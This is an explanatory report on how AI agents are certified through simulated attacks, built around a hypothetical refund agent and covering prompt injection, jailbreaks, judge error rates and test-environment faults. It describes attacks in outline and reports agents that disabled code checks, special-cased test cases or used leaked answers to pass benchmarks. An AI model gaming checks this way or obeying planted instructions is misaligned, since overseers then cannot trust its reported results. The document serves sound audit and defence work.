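# Simulated attacks as audit evidence for AI agents: how many tests, what counts as a pass, and what a pass is worth

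## AI agents, attacks on them and the audits that simulate such attacks

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text. It can send email, change records, run code or move money through the tools its operator connects to it. Companies sell agents for customer service, accounting and software work, and many buyers want an outside check before they give one access to their customers' data. Since 2025, buyers have been able to ask for a certificate under a scheme called AIUC-1. A tester runs thousands of simulated attacks on the agent, an outside auditor reviews the safeguards around it, and both sets of results are used to decide whether the agent passes. A simulated attack, which certifiers also call an "adversarial simulation", is one attempt by a tester, scripted or machine-generated, to get the agent to break its rules.

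### A refund agent and the ways to attack it

An online shop might use an agent to answer customers in a chat window. The shop has given the agent two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. Its written instructions allow the model to refund up to $100, only on orders less than 30 days old and only to the customer who placed the order.

In a normal case, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's software sends the language model this message, along with the instructions and a description of the two tools. The model cannot access the order database directly, so it outputs a request for a look-up. The software runs the look-up and adds the result to the text, and the model processes the whole text again. The order is nine days old and cost $40, so the model outputs a request for a $40 refund, which the software forwards to the payment system. Finally, the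 model writes a polite message to the customer.

That loop is vulnerable because the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the look-up results all reach the model as text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow only the shop's instructions.

In a jailbreak, the user writes messages meant to get the model to drop its restrictions. The customer might pose as a manager, or keep pressing until the model gives way on an order from last year. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Suppose the look-up returns a delivery note with each order, and customers can write their own notes. An instruction planted in a note reaches the model whenever the agent opens that order, even if the person chatting at that moment had nothing to do with it. Attackers can also plant instructions in web pages, emails and attached documents, so an agent's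 exposure grows with every source its operator lets it read.

Those methods usually harm a shop like this one through data leakage or an unsafe tool call. Data leakage means that the agent gives information to someone who should not have it, such as another customer's address. An unsafe tool call is one that goes beyond what the operator authorised, such as a $900 refund or a look-up of a stranger's order. Both can also happen without an attacker, for example when a model mixes up two order numbers. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from the maker of a customer-service agent, lists both among the common risks of such agents, along with harmful outputs, weak rules for escalating a case, and hallucinations, which are confident false statements, for instance about a returns policy the shop has never had.

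How much damage a successful attack does depends heavily on where the shop put its $100 limit, so a language model that is fairly safe in one shop can be costly in another. If the limit exists only in the written instructions, a jailbreak can remove it. If the refund tool itself rejects anything above $100, a $900 refund will fail even when the model requests it. The model could still approve a long run of $90 refunds, unless the tool also caps the daily total.

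The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the company behind AIUC-1, made the same point in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC argued that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under proper control. It proposed defining the agent separately from the "agentic system" around it. The agent pursues a goal set from outside and chooses its own actions with some autonomy. The agentic system includes the prompts, memory, tools, permissions and points of human approval. On that view, a test should attack the whole system, including the refund tool.

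### What makes a test result evidence

The standards for auditing company accounts, which predate AI audits, require evidence to be sufficient and appropriate, where "appropriate" means both relevant and reliable.

Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim being audited. A thousand tests of whether the refund agent stays polite are irrelevant to whether it respects the $100 limit, and tests of last year's version are only partly relevant to this year's. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. Auditors generally trust evidence they obtained themselves more than evidence the company gave them, and outside sources more than inside ones. Sufficiency is about quantity. An auditor needs more evidence when the matter is riskier, and less when each piece is better. But collecting more evidence cannot make up for poor quality, so an advertised test count,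 such as ElevenLabs's 5,835, does not by itself show that the evidence is sufficient.

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a hypothetical case similar to the shop above. The risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence includes the agent's configuration (which tools it may call, how the software validates each call and what limits apply) and a record of the tool calls it actually made. Separately, an independent tester tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope.

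These pieces of evidence have different limits. A refund policy shows only what the company intended. A configuration file is better because it shows that a $100 cap existed on the day someone exported it, but it doesn't show whether the cap holds when a customer splits one claim into three.

A record of operation, such as six months of refund logs, shows how the agent behaved with real customers, which neither a policy nor a test can do. But a clean log could mean either that the safeguards worked or that nobody attacked. The company also keeps its own logs, so their reliability depends on whether anyone could have altered them, and AIUC-1 lists tamper-evident logging as something a company "may" do rather than something it "should" do. Some logs include the model's written reasoning, but AIUC told the Board that this reasoning may not match the steps the model took, and that auditors should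 prefer records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and human approvals.

A technical test includes an attack, which the log may not contain. The tester chooses when and how to attack, and sees directly whether the refund went through. The result is about as relevant as evidence can be to the claim "this agent resists attempts to extract unauthorised refunds". However, it covers only the attacks someone thought of and the configuration running at the time of the test, and it is only as reliable as the scoring.

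In AIUC's example, the final report also records the acceptance criteria, the findings, what the company fixed and retested, and the risk that remains. AIUC specifies that the institution using the agent, rather than the assessor or the tool's provider, then decides whether that risk is tolerable.

### Why the older certificates leave a gap

A company selling agents may already hold two other credentials, SOC 2 and ISO 42001. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's general controls, above all those that protect customer data. Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard* explains that in the more demanding version, Type II, the auditor assesses whether the controls worked over a stated period. ISO 42001 is an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk processes by which an organisation governs its use of AI.

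Neither an ISO 42001 audit nor a SOC 2 audit requires anyone to attack the agent. In the main stage of an ISO 42001 audit, which takes three to nine days or more, auditors read documentation and meet the people responsible, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*; the certificate lasts three years. The security executive Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that SOC 2 does not cover agent-specific risks such as prompt injection. The audit firm Sensiba, which audits against both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 and so has a reason to sell both, says that ISO 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how severely the agent fails when they do not.

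The online shop could therefore hold and deserve both credentials even if its refund agent fails against the first competent jailbreak. The evidence behind those credentials may be reliable and plentiful, but it is not relevant to whether the agent can resist a jailbreak. AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, seem to regard the two kinds of review as complementary. In October 2026 they launched a combined offering, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes.

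### AIUC-1 as it stands

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. It introduced AIUC-1, a private, voluntary standard, the same year. The standard has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The society domain covers the misuse of agents for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

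Counts of what the standard contains vary, partly because AIUC revises it every quarter and partly because people use the word "control" for different things. The release of 15 July 2026 has 53 numbered requirements, of which AIUC has retired two by merging them into others. That leaves 51:

| Domain | Active requirements |
|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 |
| B. Security | 10 |
| C. Safety | 12 |
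| D. Reliability | 4 |
| E. Accountability | 15 |
| F. Society | 2 |

Each requirement contains more specific controls. Limebear puts their number at 130, half mandatory and half optional, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for ElevenLabs. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 "controls" for the January 2026 version and Zeltser gives "50+", but both figures evidently refer to what AIUC calls requirements.

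No agent has to meet every requirement. AIUC decides which requirements apply based on what the agent can do, so a voice agent faces voice-specific tests, while the requirement on secure patterns in generated code presumably would not apply to an agent that only looks up orders and issues refunds. AIUC also treats some requirements as optional, including the one on flagging high-risk outputs for human review.

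Six of the 51 require third-party testing at least every three months. The right-hand column below gives each in the shop's terms.

| Requirement | Subject of the test | A failure by the refund agent, for example |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Adversarial robustness, including prompt injection and jailbreaks | It follows an instruction hidden in a delivery note |
| C010 | Harmful outputs | It insults an angry customer |
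| C011 | Out-of-scope outputs | It gives medical advice about a food supplement |
| C012 | Further high-risk outputs that the company's own risk list names | It promises compensation the shop never offers |
| D002 | Hallucinations | It invents a 90-day returns policy |
| D004 | Tool calls | It refunds an order that belongs to someone else |

Most of the other 45 requirements rest on policies, configurations, logs and similar material. Exceptions include the company's own testing before it deploys a change (C002) and simulated attacks on the agent's public endpoints (B004). For the two requirements on society, the core evidence is a set of test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the company can satisfy them with a document about somebody else's test of a component. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at what testing supports the society domain and parts of the safety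 domain. An AIUC-1 certificate thus rests largely on a conventional audit of controls. The simulated attacks bear on only a handful of its requirements, though SOC 2 and ISO 42001 have no equivalent for these.

*What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, describes four stages on the way to a certificate. The first is a gap assessment. Once the parties have agreed which agent is in scope, usually the riskiest one, AIUC's team gathers the company's policies, technical documentation and existing safeguards and identifies what is missing. In the second stage, remediation, the company fills the gaps with AIUC's help. AIUC then tests the agent in production for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Finally, the auditor evaluates the evidence and determines whether the agent conforms to the standard.

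Schellman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives five to ten weeks for organisations that already have AI governance in place. A company that builds on a certified platform can finish faster because part of the work is already done. Limebear claims that ElevenLabs's customers start with up to 75% of the requirements met, and that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its voice agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time spent configuring the tests.

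The certificate is valid for 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and a full audit follows after a year. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who wants to know how the agent did last quarter has to ask for the retest results.

By late 2026, holders of AIUC-1 certification included ElevenLabs (voice AI), Fin (a customer-service agent), UiPath (automation), Recraft (a design tool), Fieldguide (an audit platform) and BlackLine (a financial-operations platform; Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

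### Who tests, who audits and who issues the certificate

The standard calls for a company to "appoint expert third parties" for the tests and to keep records of their qualifications and independence. Under the current certification model, AIUC is the tester. It is a third party in the sense that it is not the company selling the agent.

AIUC accredits outside firms to audit the controls. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as following it. Sensiba moved from provisional to full accreditation in November 2026. It describes the audit as a review of production code, configuration and logs. The certification body BSI, in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, calls its part the "Operational Controls Audit" and defines it as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The auditors' role in the early stages varies.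 Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and leaves the gap assessment and remediation to AIUC, whereas Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes scoping and evidence collection as work that Sensiba does with the client.

AIUC, the scheme's owner, issues the certificate, though published accounts disagree on this. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it does so after reviewing the assessment materials. The service page of Sensiba, an accredited auditor, says that the auditor issues an audit report, which goes to AIUC, and that AIUC then issues the certificate. Zeltser describes the same process. Limebear, a certificate holder, writes in a marketing article that the auditor evaluates all the evidence and then decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC and Sensiba are better placed to know. Schellman's account ends with the auditor's determination of conformance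 and doesn't say who issues the certificate. The difference may be small in practice, since AIUC seems very unlikely to certify an agent that its auditor had found not to conform.

AIUC therefore writes the standard, accredits the auditors, attacks the agent, issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents. Zack Korman, a critic whom Zeltser cites, has argued that this combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. The test results come from outside the company under audit, which counts in favour of their reliability. But the auditor did not run the attacks, and has to rely on AIUC both to choose them and to judge which ones succeeded.

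## How a simulated attack is built, run and scored

A tester begins by choosing a harm to look for and a way to attack. AIUC-1 has a taxonomy of 86 risk categories and 73 attack categories for this, according to *The First Certified AI Agents in Legal* (2026), an announcement by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms.

Pairing every risk with every attack gives 6,278 combinations. Harvey's agents went through "more than 3,000 unique tests", about half that number. Many pairs make no sense for a given product, so leaving some out isn't a fault in itself, but somebody had to decide which ones to skip. Category counts are hard to compare between certificates. ElevenLabs reported 14 risk categories for its 5,835 tests, an average of about 417 tests per category, but its categories may be broader than Harvey's 86.

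### One test on the refund agent

Suppose the tester picks an unauthorised refund as the risk and prompt injection as the attack. The tester gives the agent an ordinary job, such as telling a customer when a parcel will arrive. The attacker's text goes in the delivery note, and the attacker's goal is a $60 refund on an order from last year. The tester also sets up the shop's records and writes a rule for deciding whether the attack worked, which in this case is that a refund on last year's order exists when the run ends. It is best to settle that rule before the run, because a strange transcript is easy to explain away afterwards.

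ElevenLabs says it bases its test scenarios on documented failures of real AI systems. Fieldguide says its tests included client evidence and engagement documents, to reflect audit work rather than a generic chatbot. Both approaches make the tests more relevant, but scenarios drawn from past failures will be weaker at testing for attacks nobody has seen yet.

One scenario can produce many tests. The simplest method is to send every agent the same fixed prompts. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this "model testing". Fixed prompts let a tester compare this quarter's agent with last quarter's, but a developer who has seen them can patch the agent against those exact words.

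Machine-generated variants make such patching harder. A language model takes an existing attack and rewords it, lengthens it or combines it with another. *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes one such tool, AgentVigil, which starts from a set of templates and divides its effort between refining the ones that score well and trying new ones. Testers can also vary the language. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a joint exercise on fraud and data leakage that used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages. Forty rewordings of one delivery note provide less evidence than forty different attacks, and working out how much less requires some statistics.

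In a multi-turn attack, a second language model plays the customer. It receives a goal, reads each of the agent's replies and writes the next message. This can imitate a customer who keeps pressing until the agent gives in, which a single fixed prompt cannot. But the result then depends on how good the attacking model is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 model-simulated ones on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The simulated users created an "easy mode" that inflated the agents' success rates. They played ordinary customers, not attackers, but a model that is too agreeable as a customer may also give up too soon as a fraudster. Attacks by people, for which NIST reserves the term "red teaming", are a useful supplement.

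The tester then runs the attack against the live product or a copy of it. Schellman and Fieldguide describe AIUC-1 tests on the deployed agent. *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, by Moras, describes two rounds of testing of the coding tool Cursor, with several thousand scenarios on "a representative enterprise configuration". That configuration is probably close to what most business customers run, but not identical to any one customer's setup.

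A successful attack on the live refund agent pays out real money, which the shop then has to recover. Testers can avoid this by attacking a copy of the agent that uses mock tools. The mock refund tool accepts the same requests as the real one and returns a plausible confirmation, but doesn't pay out any money.

During the run, software saves each message, each tool request with its parameters, and each result. AIUC-1 also calls for a record of the test cases, methods and outcomes, with restricted access. The restriction is sensible because a list of successful attacks would help a real attacker.

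Suppose the agent tells the customer that the parcel will arrive on Thursday but also requests the $60 refund. The judge marks the run as a failure, and someone then grades its severity. Under AIUC-1, companies should define severity levels, with examples, to suit their business and risk tolerance. This shop might class a $60 loss as moderate and a leaked home address as critical. The grade affects both how quickly the company has to fix the problem and the verdict on the whole set of tests.

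### Checking what the agent said and what it did

In that run, the agent's messages to the customer were all harmless, so a judge who read only the chat would have passed it. The judge has to look at the tool calls or the shop's records to catch the failure.

The best-known public example is AgentDojo, a simulated environment released by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024. It has more than 900 tests, set in an office suite, a bank, a travel-booking service and the messaging app Slack. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), each test pairs an ordinary job, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text is placed inside realistic content, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, fixed code checks the simulated system to see whether the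 agent sent the email or moved the money, so scoring doesn't require a language model.

As a control, AgentDojo also lets testers give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't carry out the goal even then, its failure to do so under attack is very weak evidence that it resisted the attack.

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. But newer environments are more complex. AgentDyn, a 2026 extension of AgentDojo, combines 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals into 560 attack cases across GitHub, shopping and daily life. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn's workflows are longer and include helpful third-party instructions. That is closer to a real shop, where a delivery note may contain a legitimate instruction to leave the parcel with a neighbour. An agent that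 ignored every instruction in a note would be safe from this attack but would fail to follow legitimate instructions too.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a generative benchmark that can run on AgentDyn's tasks, classifies those tasks by how much the user leaves unspecified. In 42 of the 60 tasks, the user leaves open either the action or its details, so the agent has to work out the rest from what it reads. *AutoDojo* also relays results for CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that needs detailed policies for each setting. On AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL with any model tested, but the agents also completed none of their ordinary tasks.

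A test set needs legitimate requests as well as attacks, because an agent that refuses every refund would also block every fraudulent one. Cursor's test set included both. NIST's definition of a guardrail violation includes withholding permitted content as well as releasing prohibited content.

Checking the system can also miss failures, because someone has to write a check for each scenario and it catches only what that person foresaw. If the check looks for any single refund above $100, an agent that approves three refunds of $90 on the same $90 order will pass.

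A blocked attempt is harder to score. Suppose the model requests a $900 refund and the refund tool rejects it. The shop's records haven't changed, so a check of the final state gives a pass, but a check of the tool calls finds an unauthorised request. The agentic system as a whole stopped the attack, which is what the shop's owner cares about most. But the model failed, and only one safeguard prevented the refund. AIUC's example for the Financial Stability Board treats the attempt as the risk, which suggests that a tester should at least record it as a finding.

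Other failures leave nothing in the records to check. If the agent insults a customer or invents a returns policy, the failure appears only in the transcript, so a person or a language model has to read it. When there are thousands of transcripts, a model usually does this. Neither Harvey nor Cursor specified in its announcement who or what judged the runs.

### What judge errors do to the count

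A judge can miss a real failure, or flag a run in which nothing went wrong. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that the judge catches. Specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless runs that the judge correctly passes. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will report failures at a rate of

p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the real failures caught, and the second is the false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this classical formula from the study of misclassification to language-model judges.

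Take 3,000 tests of an agent that truly fails 0.5% of them, and a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The expected results, rounded to whole runs, are:

| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| No failure | 30 | 2,955 | 2,985 |
| Total | 42 | 2,958 | 3,000 |

The judge reports 42 failures, a rate of 1.4%, which is nearly three times the true rate. Fewer than a third of the 42 are real. Even with a specificity of 99%, false alarms outnumber real failures two to one because real failures are so rare here.

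It is possible to run the formula backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set with known labels, and then solving for p. If r is the rate that the judge reported,

p = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With the exact figures above, it corrects the reported 1.395% to 0.5%. When failures are this rare, however, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the estimate of specificity. If the calibration had put specificity at 99.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be 1.1%. At 98.5%, it would be below zero. Even 500 hand-labelled harmless runs leave a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points on a specificity of 99%, so the correction is not much help for an agent that rarely fails.

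Reading the transcripts helps more, but mainly with the false alarms. A person can review the 42 flagged runs and discard the 30 in which nothing happened. The three missed failures are among the 2,958 runs that the judge passed, and a sample of 300 of those would probably contain none of them. The company seeking a certificate also has an incentive to dispute false alarms but not mistaken passes. After review, the count is therefore likely to be too low, in this case 12 instead of 15. If the agent had only one real failure in all the runs, this judge would miss it one time in five, and the tester would report none.

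### How well model judges agree with people

Several recent measurements suggest that models judging safety failures agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Is it my preference?* (2026), which studies attacks on agents' memory, compared a model's labels with human ones on 200 items. The model matched the final human label 90% of the time, while two people matched each other 88.5% of the time. On 25 security reviews of tool descriptions, the model did slightly worse than the people, at 88% against 92%. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two models and three people score 80 samples on a five-point severity scale. Models and people gave the same score about 85% to 87% of the time, at least as often as the people agreed with each other.

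However, agreement is the wrong number to put into the formula, because it combines misses and false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, reports the two separately for 500 responses, on which overall agreement was 90.8%. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe responses, a sensitivity of 98%, but it also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, for a specificity of 86%. In all 43, the model had refused the request and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. With the same error rates on the 3,000 refund tests, that judge would flag about 15 real failures and raise about 409 false alarms.

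The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) mostly erred in the other direction. Two experts checked 270 responses and found that the judge had missed 26 violations, mostly subtle ones, and raised about 10 false alarms. The paper describes this as missing one violation in ten, but its 9.6% is a share of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed roughly 13% of the violations.

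A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. A tester who validated a judge only on violent content would therefore know little about how well it assesses a refund agent's promises about money.

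*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automated judges. People labelled 6,642 responses from chat models under attack, and four judges did only slightly better than chance at matching those labels. Using several judges at once did not solve the problem, because on some topics they were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

That study's design makes the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test run. The researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the refusals that are easy to judge. The four judges were also older open models, one based on Llama 2, and the study did not involve agents' tools.

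The finding about false alarms is more relevant to certification. People considered only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged responses harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. A tester who generates many variants and counts the attack as successful at the first flag will have the same problem.

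*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies the case closest to the refund agent, a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. It used simulated conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. People read the full transcripts and compared their findings with the results of the automated gate that passes or fails each conversation. In one batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed.

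The judge behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. But its scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it recorded 113 of the 114 as brand voice problems. The gate did not use the scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule.

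These were ordinary defects in one company's product rather than successful attacks, and the numbers are small. Still, the study shows that a tester needs to measure the sensitivity of the whole procedure, including the scoring form and whatever turns scores into a verdict, because testing the model alone would have missed the problem.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge did worst on defects that span several turns. In one scenario, the customer mentions a dairy allergy halfway through and then asks the agent to confirm the order, so the judge has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart. A claim split into three would pose a similar problem when judging the refund agent, because each refund looks fine by itself.

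The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot help when a judge reports zero failures, because there is nothing to scale up. Either a perfect agent or a judge that catches nothing would produce that result. To interpret the "zero critical failures" in Harvey's announcement, a reader would need to know how many planted failures the same procedure catches.

### Faults in the test environment

A run scored by a perfect judge is still unreliable if the test environment was wrong. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranks environments from least to most realistic: recorded logs, tools imitated by a language model, isolated copies of systems, and live systems. Imitating tools with a language model is fast, but the paper cites a false positive rate of 31.2% for it. The paper also found that more realistic benchmarks consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour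 than less realistic ones on similar risks. An unrealistic environment can therefore distort the result in either direction, and the second finding suggests that it often makes the agent look safer than it is.

Simulated tools can get error messages wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared mock versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Mocks based on the documentation alone returned generic errors where the real server returned specific codes. This could change the outcome of a refund test, because an agent that would stop when the real payment system returned a code for "already refunded" might try again after a vague error. Unrealistic responses can also help an agent recognise that it is in a test.

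*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports its largest prediction errors where the test environment matched production poorly. The paper explains that testers use simulations anyway because an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak data or make damaging changes during the test, the same harms the test is meant to predict.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes making tests more realistic in stages. Testers would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then run selected scenarios on staging copies of real applications, and finally test in limited real workflows, with a person approving any action that matters. For the shop, the last stage might be one day of live tests with an employee checking each payout.

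Another fault is a test environment that contains the answer. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, searched its own evaluation logs for such cases and published the results in late 2025. In tests of hacking skill, agents found a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. GPT-5 solved three challenges and o3 solved one by looking up published solutions online.

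CAISI also found agents that satisfied the automated check without doing the task. One test required the agent to bring down a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead. On a coding benchmark of 498 tasks, o4-mini passed five by disabling checks in the code or adding special logic for the test cases. CAISI found these cases by having a language model search the transcripts and people confirm the results. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

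A leaked answer made the agents look more capable in those tests of ability, and it would make them look safer in a safety test. For example, if the mock database labels last year's order "test order, do not refund", the agent may refuse the refund because of the label, so a pass would not be evidence that it resists prompt injection.

Finally, a test can reach real systems. For example, a copy of the refund agent that still has the shop's real email password can email real customers. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, and practice runs of the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in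 safeguards.

The guidance is for tests of cyber capability, in which agents may be able to run code with their safeguards switched off. Most customer-service tests are less dangerous. The shop could follow the guidance simply by giving the agent a payment credential that works only on a test account and expires that evening. Telling the agent in the prompt not to touch real accounts would be a poor substitute, and could also change the behaviour the tester is trying to measure.

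## What a count of thousands of tests shows

Announcements of AIUC-1 certificates usually give the number of tests and little else about them. Whether a few thousand is a lot depends on what the company counted as one test, how the tests were spread across risks, and how similar they were.

### What the companies counted

In its announcement, ElevenLabs calls its 5,835 tests "technical tests" but also says certification involves more than 5,000 "adversarial simulations". Both terms probably refer to the same tests. However, AIUC-1 also tests for hallucinations, which can occur without an attacker, so some of the 5,835 may have been ordinary questions.

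UiPath (2026) also describes one number in two ways in the press release on its certification. A co-founder of AIUC mentions "2000+ technical evaluations", and a later passage refers to more than 2,000 "enterprise risk scenarios". These can both be true if each scenario ran once. The tests covered three products, so an even split would give each product about 670 tests.

Harvey refers to "unique tests", which seems to rule out exact repeats but not reworded versions of the same test. Moras counts Cursor's tests in scenarios and gives no exact figure. If Cursor changed its safeguards between the two rounds, the earlier tests covered an outdated version of the agent. The benign scenarios don't measure resistance to attack.

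| Company | Published count | Unit | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 5,835 | Technical tests | Not given |
| Harvey | More than 3,000 | Unique tests | Zero critical failures |
| UiPath | More than 2,000 | Technical evaluations, or scenarios | Not given |
| Cursor | Several thousand | Scenarios | Not given; "passed" |

Descriptions of the scheme itself also vary. In November 2025, UiPath described quarterly testing across "1,000+ enterprise risk scenarios", and Intercom, which makes Fin, used nearly the same words.

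The delivery-note attack on last year's order is one scenario for the refund agent. A variant is one wording of the planted instruction. A run is one test of the agent with that wording. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same wording can fail on one run and succeed on the next. A count of 3,000 could mean 3,000 scenarios run once each, 150 scenarios in 20 wordings each, or 300 scenarios run ten times each. Apart from Harvey's "unique", nothing in the four announcements shows which of these a count means.

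Other test programmes define the unit more clearly. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a safety benchmark for chat systems. Its official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, across 12 hazard categories, so the unit is one prompt.

The certificate holders' private reports may well contain the missing detail. Moras says that Cursor's report, with detailed test results, is available through the company's trust portal, and Limebear says that AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each risk category. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that evidence on high-risk systems include test methods, conditions, limitations and results. To use any of the arithmetic below, a buyer would need to ask for the certificate holder's report.

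### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose the refund agent completes 3,000 tests with no failures. The result is hypothetical because only Harvey, of the four companies, gives a failure count in its announcement, and that count of zero covers only critical failures.

If an agent fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails one attack in 200 would have almost no chance of passing 3,000 in a row, but one that fails one in 10,000 would pass them all about 74% of the time. A clean result therefore can't distinguish the second agent from one that never fails.

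The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result becomes improbable, here meaning a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), because a small trial with no serious side effects poses the same problem. For 3,000 tests the bound is 0.1%, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result. The true rate could be far lower.

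The bound applies to the mix of attacks in the test set. A buyer is more likely to care about a particular risk, and then only the tests of that risk count:

| Hypothetical clean result | Tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All of ElevenLabs's tests | 5,835 | 0.05% |
| A round set of 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| One of three products, sharing 2,000 tests | 667 | 0.45% |
| One of 14 categories, sharing 5,835 tests | 417 | 0.7% |
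| One of 86 categories, sharing 3,000 tests | 35 | 8.2% |
| A single test | 1 | 95% |

The last two rows use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the shortcut is too rough for small numbers of tests. The even splits are also assumptions, since a tester could sensibly put more effort into the worse risks.

An agent that gives way to one unauthorised-refund attack in 20 would still pass all 35 tests about 17% of the time. The single-test row matters because the taxonomy's 6,278 pairs of risk and attack outnumber Harvey's tests. Unless each test covered several pairs, many pairs must have had one test or none, and a single pass leaves almost any failure rate possible for that pair.

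Each category's bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so some of the 86 probably are. For 95% confidence that all 86 bounds hold, the bound for a category with 35 clean tests has to rise from 8.2% to about 19%.

A few failures raise the bound less than one might expect. The 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two, and 7.8 after three. One failure in 3,000 tests therefore gives a bound of 0.16%, compared with 0.1% for none. These results are statistically similar, even if a certifier's pass criterion treats them very differently.

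The bound for Harvey's "zero critical failures" should be calculated only from tests that could have ended in a critical failure. For example, a test of whether the agent insults an angry customer provides no evidence about whether it leaks addresses. If only 500 of 3,000 tests could have ended in a critical failure, the upper bound on the critical failure rate is 0.6% for attacks of that kind. The announcement doesn't include the number of such tests.

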